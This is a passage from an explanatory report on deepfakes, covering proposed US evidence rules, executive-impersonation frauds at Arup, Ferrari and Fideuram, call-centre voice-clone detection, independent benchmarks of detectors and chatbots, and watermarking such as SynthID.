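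Cheng's argument depends on jurors noticing that their judgment has become unreliable. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question that assumption in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Capra's more basic objection is that general suspicion lowers trust in real and fake videos alike, so it doesn't help jurors tell them apart.

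The existing cases can't settle this disagreement. Several show that judges can dismiss a bare accusation without a new rule, though the New York ruling shows that they don't always. The higher standard is meant for cases where the challenger has strong evidence of AI fabrication but the opponent can still meet the low standard by calling a witness familiar with the disputed item. Courts have hardly faced that situation, and none of the five cases in Capra's table involved it.

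The Justice Department told the committee that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposed Rule 707 addresses speculative future needs, according to Williams (2026), in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A witness at a January 2026 hearing reported finding no case in which anyone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be true, because the witness's finding concerned only generative AI, while the proposed rule also covers systems that don't generate content, such as facial recognition and most deepfake detectors.

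In May 2026 the committee held both proposals back. After receiving more than 70 written responses on Rule 707, it decided that the revised version needed more study and another round of comment. It concluded that a deepfake rule wasn't warranted for now, but chose to keep refining a draft it could use quickly if that changed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years.

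The committee heard from technical specialists in Boston on October 15. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. If she is right, no expert could honestly tell a court that an image detector had a low error rate on new fakes. But this is only a prediction, and Anderson works on provenance systems, the main alternative to detection. The panel also included Hany Farid and V.S. Subrahmanian, who develop detection methods. Capra's draft of Rule 901(c) had not been approved when the panel met, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

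Under Rule 901(c), once a challenger had presented enough evidence that a recording was fabricated, the party offering it would lose the dispute over its authenticity if the judge still couldn't tell whether it was real. The rule would protect people like Eiswert from fabricated recordings, though it wouldn't make a good fake easier to recognise. It would be harder on someone with a genuine recording and little else to support it. The casino in Nevada had its original files and could pay an analyst to vouch for them, but a tenant who recorded a landlord's threat on a phone she has since lost may have only a copy and her own word.

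## Have detectors stopped fraud?

An employee who gets a call from the boss about an urgent payment has to decide during the call or soon afterwards, whereas courts can take months over a disputed recording, as India's Supreme Court has with the Manipur clips. Few people record their calls and video meetings, so there is usually no file to run through a detector. If the company loses the money, it has little reason to publicise what went wrong.

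Published accounts of the best-known impersonations of executives don't mention a detector. At Ferrari, a fraud attempt failed because an executive asked the caller a question. At Arup, an employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, after the money had gone. Detectors may well have stopped other frauds that nobody has described in public.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an invitation that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The fullest official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. It doesn't name Arup, but it describes how the fraud worked:

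1. The fraudsters downloaded public video and audio of the chief financial officer and used them to make a fake video meeting in advance.
2. They emailed the employee an invitation to a group meeting about confidential transactions.
3. They played the recording in the meeting, then ended the meeting on a pretext.
4. They sent further payment instructions by messaging app.
5. The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

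The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls, and told other employees to attend the meeting. The employee made 15 transfers within a week. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, and that he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in the UK. Police received a report on January 29. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

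Some details changed as the story developed. The Standard initially reported that the transfers took a month, not a week. In a warning to residents, the Macao government said the invitation came by SMS, but the Hong Kong government said it came by email. Kong reported in *Everyone looked real* that everyone on the video calls except the victim was fake. The Hong Kong government's later account mentions only footage of the chief financial officer, so it's unclear how the fraudsters produced the other participants.

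In early February, police said the deepfake videos in the meeting were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). It's less clear what happened in the one-to-one calls.

None of these accounts mentions a detector. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) and said it hadn't compromised any of the company's systems. A detector monitoring the meeting might have flagged the picture or the sound, but it couldn't have checked the emails and text messages. Asking the other participants a question would have been a simpler test, because a recording can't answer.

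The same trick worked again in Hong Kong that May. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudsters played altered public footage in that meeting too.

### A book title at Ferrari

A more interactive fraud attempt failed at Ferrari in 2024. An executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, with the same southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different number because he needed to discuss a confidential deal. According to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*, he said the deal might run into problems connected with China and required a currency hedge.

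A Ferrari executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation in the voice of a caller posing as Vigna, the company's chief executive. He asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits this simple test with preventing a potentially major loss. Fortune (2024) mentions another elaborate attempt that failed, in which fraudsters imitated Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising company WPP.

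The question would have worked equally well against a human impressionist. It depended on a fact the fraudster couldn't look up, but someone who had broken into Vigna's email might have known the title. These cases also can't show how often such questions work, because companies may be more willing to disclose a failed fraud than a successful one.

The Ferrari executive became suspicious partly because of how the caller sounded, but few people can rely on that. Malinka and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, in which non-experts identified deepfakes with an average accuracy of only 55.5%. They also cite controlled experiments that found no reliable improvement from training. These findings weaken the case for the user training that *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis* (Kurashima, 2025) recommends alongside AI detection tools. Training may still help if it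 teaches people to call back, but it probably won't enable them to recognize a cloned voice.

### Three channels, one group of fraudsters

Knowing the person being impersonated doesn't always prevent fraud either. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The sender asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Molesini then received a phone call in the voice of a lawyer he knew personally, followed by emails with the account details, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). He had the finance department send €95 million abroad.

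Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed sources for the claim that AI cloned the lawyer's voice. Neither article mentions a recording of the call, so a forensic analyst may have nothing to examine.

The message, the call and the emails supported one another, but the fraudsters controlled all three. Molesini needed to call Messina or the lawyer on a number he already had.

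Some frauds may not need a deepfake. International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) reported that a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated the chairman on WhatsApp. If the scammers used only text, a voice or video detector would have had nothing to check.

### Listening for clones in call centres

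Call centres are better suited to detectors than Arup's finance office was. The audio already passes through the company's systems, so software can analyse it during the call and warn the agent. Agents can't be expected to recognise a cloned voice by ear. American Banker's *Michigan credit union blocks fraud with deepfake detection* quotes a fraud specialist who called it "an impossible task". He said that when he played a clone of his voice beside a real recording at industry conferences, 80% of people picked the clone as real. Many of them presumably didn't know his voice, but agents usually don't know the customer's voice either.

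Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft ran an unusually realistic test for *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025). They had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent calls with call-centre agents, using voice generators of their choice. The calls yielded 2,263 segments, 1,120 of which contained synthetic speech. Some participants fed the fake voice directly into the phone, and others played it through a loudspeaker.

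The researchers compared three detectors at a false alarm rate of 1%. The highest detection rate for fake voices fed directly into the call was 89.4%. The detector that did best overall caught 88.2% of those voices but only 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Detectors trained only on standard research data did much worse on these calls. Adding training examples that had passed through real phone calls helped more than using a larger model.

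These results are more relevant to a bank than results from clean studio recordings would be, but the team tested its own systems on private data. The test also included only 1,143 genuine segments, so a 1% false alarm rate means about 11 false alarms, which is a small number for predicting what would happen over a million calls.

### One hundred clones in a million calls

Suppose a call centre receives 1 million calls, of which 100 use voice clones. Its detector catches 90% of the clones and has a false alarm rate of 1%, roughly the performance Delgado and colleagues measured on directly fed voices. The detector raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. The table also shows the results for lower false alarm rates, assuming the detector still catches 90% of clones.

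| False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Even at a 1% false alarm rate, the alerts are useful because they raise the chance that a call uses a clone from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. That increase justifies an extra security question or a call back to the customer's registered number. If each check took five minutes, checking every alert would take about 840 hours of staff time.

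Refusing every flagged caller would turn away 111 real customers for each clone stopped. The same customers might be refused repeatedly if a bad line or an unusual voice causes the software to misclassify them. The detector would correctly identify a speech-generating device's voice as synthetic, but the person using it would still be a real customer.

The call centre could get better results by using the detector only on risky requests, such as large payments to new accounts. If 1 in 100 of those calls used a clone, nearly half of the alerts would be right at the same 1% false alarm rate. The detector would still miss one clone in ten, so agents should still do their normal checks when there is no alert.

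Vendors' figures are hard to compare with this example. Reality Defender describes a deployment at an unnamed bank that covered more than 1.7 million customer calls. Biometric Update's *How a global bank mitigates contact center deepfake threats*, a promotion for one of Reality Defender's reports, advertises real-time detection "with 99.99% accuracy". A program that never raised an alert would also be 99.99% accurate in the hypothetical call centre.

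An independent test produced a very different result. The company Podonos ran Reality Defender's detector at its default threshold, and it flagged 53.7% of real clips as fake, according to results reproduced in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026). Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work for a competitor of Reality Defender, but the scores are Podonos's. The clips were short recordings of English speech, not phone calls, and a bank could set a different threshold. Before buying a detector, a bank could run it on a large sample of its own past calls and count the alerts.

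Nobody knows whether 100 clones in a million calls is a realistic rate. Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes in the first five months of 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). But a victim may not realise a voice was cloned, and police can't count frauds that nobody reports. India has no separate national figure for voice-clone fraud. ABA Banking Journal (2026), a US trade publication, describes such attacks as "not yet universal" but rapidly increasing.

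### Face swaps and scam advertisements

Many lenders ask online applicants for a selfie or a short video, which software compares with an identity document. A fraudster who has stolen someone's identity can pass this check with a face-swapping program. From September 2022 to July 2023, a Hong Kong group allegedly did this to apply for loans from finance companies. The applications involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people.

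Police uncovered that group through an intelligence-led investigation. In its account, the government doesn't say whether any lender's software had flagged an application or how many applications the group made, so the account can't show how well selfie checks work. Lenders and employers who interview candidates by video rarely publish how many face swaps they stop or how many real applicants they wrongly reject.

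Counts of attempts can also differ widely. The legislator whose question prompted the government's account cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in Hong Kong's deepfake scams in early 2024, but police had received three reports since the start of 2023. The study may have counted attempts that companies blocked or covered a different kind of fraud. Either way, a tenfold rise is hard to interpret without the number of cases it started from.

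Hong Kong police suggest asking the person in a video interview or call to turn their head, and watching for glitches. That would have exposed the recording used on Arup, but it is a weaker test of a live face swap, especially as generators improve. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. He didn't find it very convincing, but that was around 2024.

Scam advertisements are different because the fake stays online, where anyone can examine it. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Hong Kong police learned of 21 deepfake clips that impersonated officials or celebrities, many of them presumably promoting dubious investments. Members of the public reported 19, and police found the other two. Platforms removed all 21 at the request of police, who had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

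Nobody knows how many other clips were circulating, so these numbers don't show what share was caught. The government doesn't mention a detector or a false alarm rate. Detecting AI also wouldn't be enough to identify a fraudulent advertisement, since companies can legitimately use AI in their advertising. The person's consent to appear is what matters, and they can confirm or deny it without a detector, as with the fake video of Catherine Connolly.

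### Call-backs, second approvals and payment delays

The best argument for calling back is that it works no matter how the fraudster faked the request. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to someone who sounded like an acquaintance, then contacted the real acquaintance and learned that he had never called. Both checks exposed the fraud, but only after the money had been sent.

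IFEC (2025), a Hong Kong body that educates investors, passes on police advice to check transfer requests through multiple channels and to agree on a secret code word. Fideuram's loss shows that using several channels is no protection if the fraudster chooses them. Seth advises calling back on a number already saved in the phone. Replying to a message is riskier, even if it comes from a colleague's real account, because a thief may control the account. Hong Kong police recorded 1,250 cases of unauthorised access to online accounts in the first five months of 2026.

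The evidence for call-backs and personal questions is individual cases like these and sensible reasoning. A company could gather more by sending staff fake payment requests and counting how many call back, which would be a better guide than asking people how confident they are. In Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026), 89% of Australians thought they could spot a deepfake scam, but only 42% were accurate when tested.

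There is even less evidence that second approvals stop fraud. At Fideuram, the chairman had to go through the finance department, so more than one person handled the payments. That didn't stop them, perhaps because everyone trusted the chairman's account of the deal. A second approver who relies on the same false information adds little protection, like a second detector with the same blind spot. The second person needs to contact the supposed source of the request independently.

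The best figures are for payment delays and recalls, although they cover all kinds of scams. Hong Kong police work with banks to identify likely victims and persuade them to stop sending money. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ3* reports that this scheme prevented 7,987 cases and saved more than HK$780 million between May 2023 and March 2026, or about HK$98,000 per case. However, Hong Kong lost about HK$8.1 billion to fraud in 2025 alone. The scheme's figures come from the government that runs it, and some of the victims it persuaded might have stopped anyway.

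Seth reports that India's system for reporting fraud and blocking transfers had saved more than 111 billion rupees across 3.28 million complaints by the end of June 2026. Fideuram recovered more than half of its money after it noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. One Chinese bank returned €40 million immediately. About €36 million was still missing in September, after passing through a series of accounts and into cryptocurrency. Holding the first transfer for a day might have saved more if somebody had contacted Messina in that time.

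Unlike call-backs, detectors can check every call without anyone having to doubt the boss. An alert could give a nervous employee a reason to hang up and call back. But for a large payment to a new account, a company should require the call-back even without an alert, because the detector may miss a cloned voice or the request may arrive as text.

Payment checks raise false alarms too. ABA Banking Journal notes that rules-based fraud systems often flag many legitimate transactions. A mistaken hold can be costly if a house purchase or a payroll depends on the money arriving that day. For most payments, though, a hold means a short delay and a phone call, which is much less harmful than refusing a real customer because of how they sound.

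## How often are detectors wrong in independent tests?

In one large test on suspicious media from 2024, the most accurate commercial tools misjudged 11% of audio, 14% of images and 22% of videos. Most of the free research models did little better than guessing. Journalists and fact-checkers rely on published tests because they rarely have thousands of files whose origins they already know, whereas a bank can test a detector on its own past calls.

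### TrueMedia and Deepfake-Eval-2024

That test used Deepfake-Eval-2024, which Chandra and colleagues built partly from submissions to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public in September. Users uploaded a file, pasted a link or tagged TrueMedia's bot on X. The researchers also added X posts that Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated.

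The set contains 2,036 videos (45 hours in total), 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The material comes from 88 websites and includes 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English. The researchers removed pictures and videos without a realistic human face, so the results don't cover fakes that show, for example, only a ballot box or a bombed building.

The researchers tested nine free models, three for each medium, and 22 commercial ones in their December 2024 versions. The commercial models came from Hive, Reality Defender, Pindrop, AI or Not, Hiya, Sensity AI and the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Contracts prevented the researchers from revealing which company got which result.

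| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best free model, AUC | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Best free model after retraining, AUC | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.56 or 0.73 |
| Most accurate commercial model, AUC | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Its accuracy | 78% | 89% | 86% |
| Fakes it missed | 23% | 16% | 21% |
| Real files it flagged (calculated) | About 21% | About 7% | About 4% |

The last row follows from the other published figures and the mix of real and fake files. The retrained image models have two possible values because the paper gives conflicting results for one of them.

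These error rates give a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 for the video model, about 12 for audio and about 20 for images. The hypothetical tool used earlier, with a ratio of 18, is about as good as the best commercial image model and much better than the best video model. Starting from even odds, a flag from that image model would raise the chance of a fake to about 95%, compared with about 79% for the video model.

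The choice of vendor also matters, especially for video. The second and third most accurate commercial video models were right 66% and 59% of the time, compared with 88% and 86% for audio. The audio results probably overstate accuracy, though, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to label recordings they couldn't trace.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that no detector matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more. The estimate comes from a second check of a tenth of the files, in which labellers disagreed on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. Two people who follow the same checklist can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The labellers could also search the web for the original file, which gave them evidence that a detector doesn't use.

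### What does a 50% drop in AUC mean?

The paper's abstract reports that the free models' AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with the data on which their developers had first tested them. These are relative drops, averaged over the three models for each medium. For AASIST, an audio model that scored 1.00 on its original data and 0.43 on the new set, the calculation is:

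**(1.00 − 0.43) ÷ 1.00 = 57%**

The other two audio models fell by 46% and 42%, which makes the average drop 48%. The same method gives 45% for images, as reported. For video, the three drops are 34%, 43% and 46%, which average 41%, not the reported 50%.

The correct percentages still understate the loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a model that falls from 1.00 to 0.50 can no longer tell real from fake, even though its AUC has dropped by only half. Measured from 0.5, the audio models lost about 97% of their advantage over guessing, the image models 92% and the video models 89%. These figures cover only nine free research models. The paper doesn't give earlier scores for the commercial ones.

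### Which files caused the most errors?

Practitioners such as Sam Gregory of WITNESS have said that detectors do much worse on languages other than English. Chandra and colleagues found only a modest gap after retraining the audio models on part of the new set. Accuracy was about 7% lower on non-English speech than on English. Background noise lowered accuracy by about 8%, and background music by about 18%. The language gap may be larger in models without this retraining, but the researchers couldn't measure it because those models did badly on every kind of recording.

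The free video models were less accurate when only part of a video was fake. Their accuracy was 31% lower when some faces were real and others altered, and 17% lower when the alteration wasn't to a face. After retraining, the first gap was 17% and the second was 35%. Most of these models check for fake faces and work on the assumption that the manipulation lasts for the whole video.

Captions and other text added to images lowered the retrained models' accuracy by 9%. The researchers found no significant difference by skin colour, but the image models were so weak overall that the test could easily have missed one. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the suspicion that darker skin helped mislead the tools in the Ghanaian case.

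### Tests on political deepfakes

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared academic, government-funded and commercial detectors on political material. The researchers used 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, a mostly American collection of political fakes and of real media that people had called fake. Ten hired annotators judged each item by eye, and specialists then reviewed the doubtful ones using fact-checks and political context. The researchers ran the commercial tools in September 2025.

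| Type of detector | Number tested | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 12 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| US government program | 3 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Commercial | 9 for images, 3 for videos | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Chatbots and similar models | 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The three government-funded detectors came from a finished programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Their developers designed them for an older family of image generators, so they were poorly suited to fakes made mostly in 2023 and 2024. Two missed more than 80% of the fake images, and the third missed nearly all of them.

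Reality Defender was the most accurate commercial tool on images, at 93.5%, and missed 5.5% of the fakes. But most of the files are fake, so one free model that labeled every file fake got 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos right. Only four of the nine commercial image tools and none of the three video tools were more accurate than that.

By either count, the study included too few real images and videos to measure a false positive rate well. Lin and colleagues list 18 real images and 27 real videos, but the scores of the model that called everything fake imply 32 of each.

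The paper also misinterprets one result, concluding that Hive's video tool labeled 66% of real videos as fake. But the model that labeled every video as fake scored zero on the same measure, so the measure must be the share of fakes missed. Hive's tool therefore missed 66% of the fake videos, even though it had the highest AUC of the three commercial video tools.

### NewsGuard's war photographs

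Blachez and colleagues looked more closely at false positives in their test for NewsGuard in late April and early May 2026. They chose 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, The Associated Press and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding smoke to suggest that a nuclear site had been destroyed.

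All 45 pictures were submitted to the free or cheapest version of each of five tools, and a score of 50% or more counted as a verdict of AI.

| Tool | Real pictures flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
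| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The article gives Hive's result on the heavy edits as both nine pictures and 73.33%, which would be 11.

The tools flagged real pictures in 10 of 75 checks (13%), with rates for individual tools ranging from 0% to 40%. Hive and Sightengine, the two tools that flagged no real pictures, missed more heavy edits than the others. A cautious threshold usually has this effect, though the tools also define AI content differently. David Lissmyr, Sightengine's founder, said its basic model is meant to detect fully AI-generated or heavily edited images and that the company has more advanced models for lighter edits.

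Hive and Sightengine wrongly flagged none of the 15 real news photographs, but 15 is too few to show that their error rates are low. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 15, so the true rate for either tool could plausibly be almost one in five. ScamAI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

There is no correct answer for the light edits, because AI changed the pictures but not the events they show. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures, probably in part because the tools define AI content differently.

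### The same tools on different pictures

The July 2026 comparison of 36 detectors by Deshmukh and colleagues also includes several of these companies' tools. The three tests show how much a tool's miss rate depends on the pictures used.

| Tool | Political fakes, September 2025 | Heavily edited war pictures, spring 2026 | Deliberately difficult fakes, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 18.5% missed | 27% or 40% missed | 70% missed |
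| Reality Defender | 5.5% missed | Not tested | 16% missed |
| Sightengine | Not tested | 67% missed | 75% missed |
| AI or Not | 12% missed | 0% missed | Not tested |

Harder test images probably explain much of the fourfold difference between Hive's results, which came ten months apart. The July set includes genuine selfies with swapped faces, and photographs in which AI altered only a small area. More than three-quarters of its images are 256 pixels or less on the longer side. A viral fake picture of a politician, in which AI may have generated the whole scene, gives a detector much more evidence to analyze.

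Neural Defend's tool also did very well in the July test, catching 99% of the difficult fakes and wrongly flagging three of the 21 real images. Its AUC was 0.979, compared with a median of 0.566 for the 24 free detectors. It took less than a fifth of a second per image, while Reality Defender took nearly 22 seconds, so slower analysis doesn't guarantee better results. But a test of 100 images can't show how the tool would do on another set, particularly on real pictures.

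Free video detectors still lag. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), published in November, tested 18 of them, including seven that use vision-language models, the type of AI that lets a chatbot interpret pictures. Many performed close to chance, which is an AUC of 0.50. Apart from a few leaders, the detectors without vision-language models scored below 0.60, and several did worse than chance. Results also varied widely depending on which generator made the video.

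It's hard to tell from these studies whether detectors are improving overall, because none ran an old and a new version of the same product on the same files. AI or Not has probably improved since Bellingcat's 2023 test, in which it missed most of the compressed AI images. But NewsGuard tested it on edited photographs, which is a different task, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much it improved.

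### Can chatbots detect fakes?

Chatbots matter because millions of people use them to find and create election information (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). During the Netanyahu rumours, Grok wrongly called the café video a deepfake.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about ineligible voters, and a depiction of a raid on a voter registration drive. They then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Because all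 the files were fake, the result is evidence that chatbots miss fakes, but it doesn't show how often they reject real pictures.

The chatbots did no better on AI-generated images in October, after a California law began requiring AI companies to attach digital labels to the images their tools make. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most of the chatbots weren't looking for the labels. The law also requires large AI companies to offer free detection tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covered thirteen companies in August and concluded that the tools needed improvement.

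Lin and colleagues' results seem to contradict the Brennan Center's. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had the highest AUC in their study for both images (0.97) and videos (0.85), but in its verdicts it missed 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos. The free vision-language models mostly did little better than guessing.

GPT-5 may have recognised well-known fakes instead of detecting signs of AI. Many of the political pictures had circulated for a year or more, and fact-checkers had written about some of them. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from looking up information online. The Brennan Center's fakes were new, so no fact-checks of them could have existed.

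The July test is consistent with this explanation. Its images were mostly obscure, and an OpenAI model had an AUC of only 0.62 on them. The best chatbot, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 0.79. Another chatbot, GLM-5.2, called all 21 real photographs fake. But the two tests used different models and instructions, so comparing them can't prove that recognition caused the difference in results. Researchers could check by giving the same chatbot old and new fakes from the same generators, with web search on and off.

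If recognition is the reason, a chatbot may be useful for checking whether someone has already debunked a picture. It would be much less useful in the first hours of a dispute, before anyone has investigated.

### Advertised and measured accuracy

Lin and colleagues note that several detector companies claim accuracy above 98% or 99%. Four of the nine commercial image tools they tested were less than 65% accurate, and two of those were below 50%.

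AI or Not claims 98.9% accuracy, based on its own evaluation on a public academic dataset. Lin and colleagues measured 89% on political images and 75% on videos. On NewsGuard's real and heavily edited pictures, the tool got 29 of 30 right, or 97%, which is consistent with its claim. The 98.9% figure may therefore be accurate for the dataset the company used but not apply to every kind of file.

ScamAI's result was further from its claim. The company advertises 95.3% accuracy but says this varies with the type of media and the method of attack. On the same 30 pictures, it got 21 right, or 70%. A gap this large is unlikely to be bad luck, even with so few pictures.

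Other companies cite outside research instead. Hive cites a 2024 study in which its model beat competitors and human experts, and Sightengine cites a study by two American universities to support its claim to the highest accuracy. Both claims could be true of the files in those studies, but Sightengine's tool missed ten of NewsGuard's 15 heavy edits. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado over the accuracy it advertised for an AI detector, although that product checked text.

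A detector's advertised accuracy is useful only if the company publishes which files it tested, how many were real, and how many of the real ones the tool flagged as fake. Readers can't tell from a single percentage whether the errors were missed fakes or real files wrongly flagged.

### Why do laboratory results fail in the field?

The best-supported explanation is that the detectors' training data doesn't resemble the files people check. Chandra and colleagues tested this by retraining the free models on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and running them on the other 40%. The audio models' average AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.90, close to the best commercial result. The models' design had not changed, so most of their failure must have come from their original training data. The researchers think better-chosen training data is also the main advantage of commercial products.

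Two of the free video models were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer generators, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Retraining the models on similar examples shrank the gap to about 5%, which suggests they had done worse because these fakes were unfamiliar.

This probably overstates how well retraining would work in a new dispute. The training and test files came from the same collection and the same year, so the fakes in both are likely to come from the same generators and even show the same politicians. It would be fairer to retrain the models on one year's fakes and test them on the next year's. Retraining hardly improved the image models, perhaps because it used only about 1,200 new images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that changes as new fakes appear, which would help if its developers could get correctly labelled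 examples quickly enough.

Laboratory data can also make a detector look better than it is. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites an analysis which found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted results on GenImage, a collection of millions of images. A detector that relies on such differences will fail on social media platforms, which compress real and fake images alike.

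Lin and colleagues compared patterns of fine and coarse detail in their political images with those in standard research collections, and found that both the authentic pictures and the fakes differed from their counterparts. Research collections often use celebrity portraits or sharp, high-resolution photographs, while most of the political images were at 720p or lower. This mismatch could explain some false positives.

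The evidence on compression and other routine processing is mixed. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark from Sumsub, an identity-verification company, in which simple changes to image quality defeated most free detectors. Lin and colleagues tested files that had already been through social media and found that further processing barely changed the results for most academic models. The two findings are compatible if the first round of processing causes most of the loss in accuracy.

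Some errors come from badly chosen thresholds, which better training data won't fix. In Lin and colleagues' test, Hive's image tool missed 18.5% of the fakes despite an AUC of 0.94. The default thresholds in *Reality Perception Gap* ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, so two detectors could label the same video differently even if they ranked it the same way.

Error rates also depend on which files are tested. Deepfake-Eval-2024 and the July image set both contain many difficult files, so their error rates are probably higher than those for ordinary uploads. These higher rates are still more relevant to an election dispute, because nobody needs a detector for a file that is obviously real or fake.

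A newsroom could choose a better threshold by testing the tool on files like the ones it usually receives. But to be reasonably sure that the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1% of real recordings, the newsroom would have to test about 300 of them without a single false positive.

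## Do watermarks and signed provenance records do better?

An AI company or a camera can deliberately add a watermark or signed provenance record when it makes a file, whereas a detector looks for traces left unintentionally. If the watermark or record is present and the checking tool works, it is usually much stronger evidence than a detector's score. But published accounts of the Biden robocall, the Slovak recording and the Maharashtra voice notes don't mention watermarks or signed provenance records.

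### How an invisible watermark works

Google's watermark, SynthID, began in August 2023 as a prototype for some customers of its Imagen image generator, according to TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?*. When Imagen makes a picture, a program called an encoder changes many of the pixels too slightly for people to see. Together the changes form a pattern that a second program, the decoder, can recognise. Google trains the two programs together on cropped, compressed and filtered pictures so that the pattern can survive those edits. In audio, the pattern is in the sound's frequencies.

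The pattern can also survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. A screenshot is a new file and doesn't carry over the original's metadata, according to PPC Land's guide to SynthID.

The decoder checks a file by measuring how strongly the pattern is present, and reports a watermark if the measurement passes a threshold. This is a statistical test, like a detector's, but it looks for one known pattern instead of anything that resembles a fake, so false positives should be much rarer. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites an October 2025 paper in which Google's researchers tested a version of SynthID for partner companies. That version detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging edits the researchers tried, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones.

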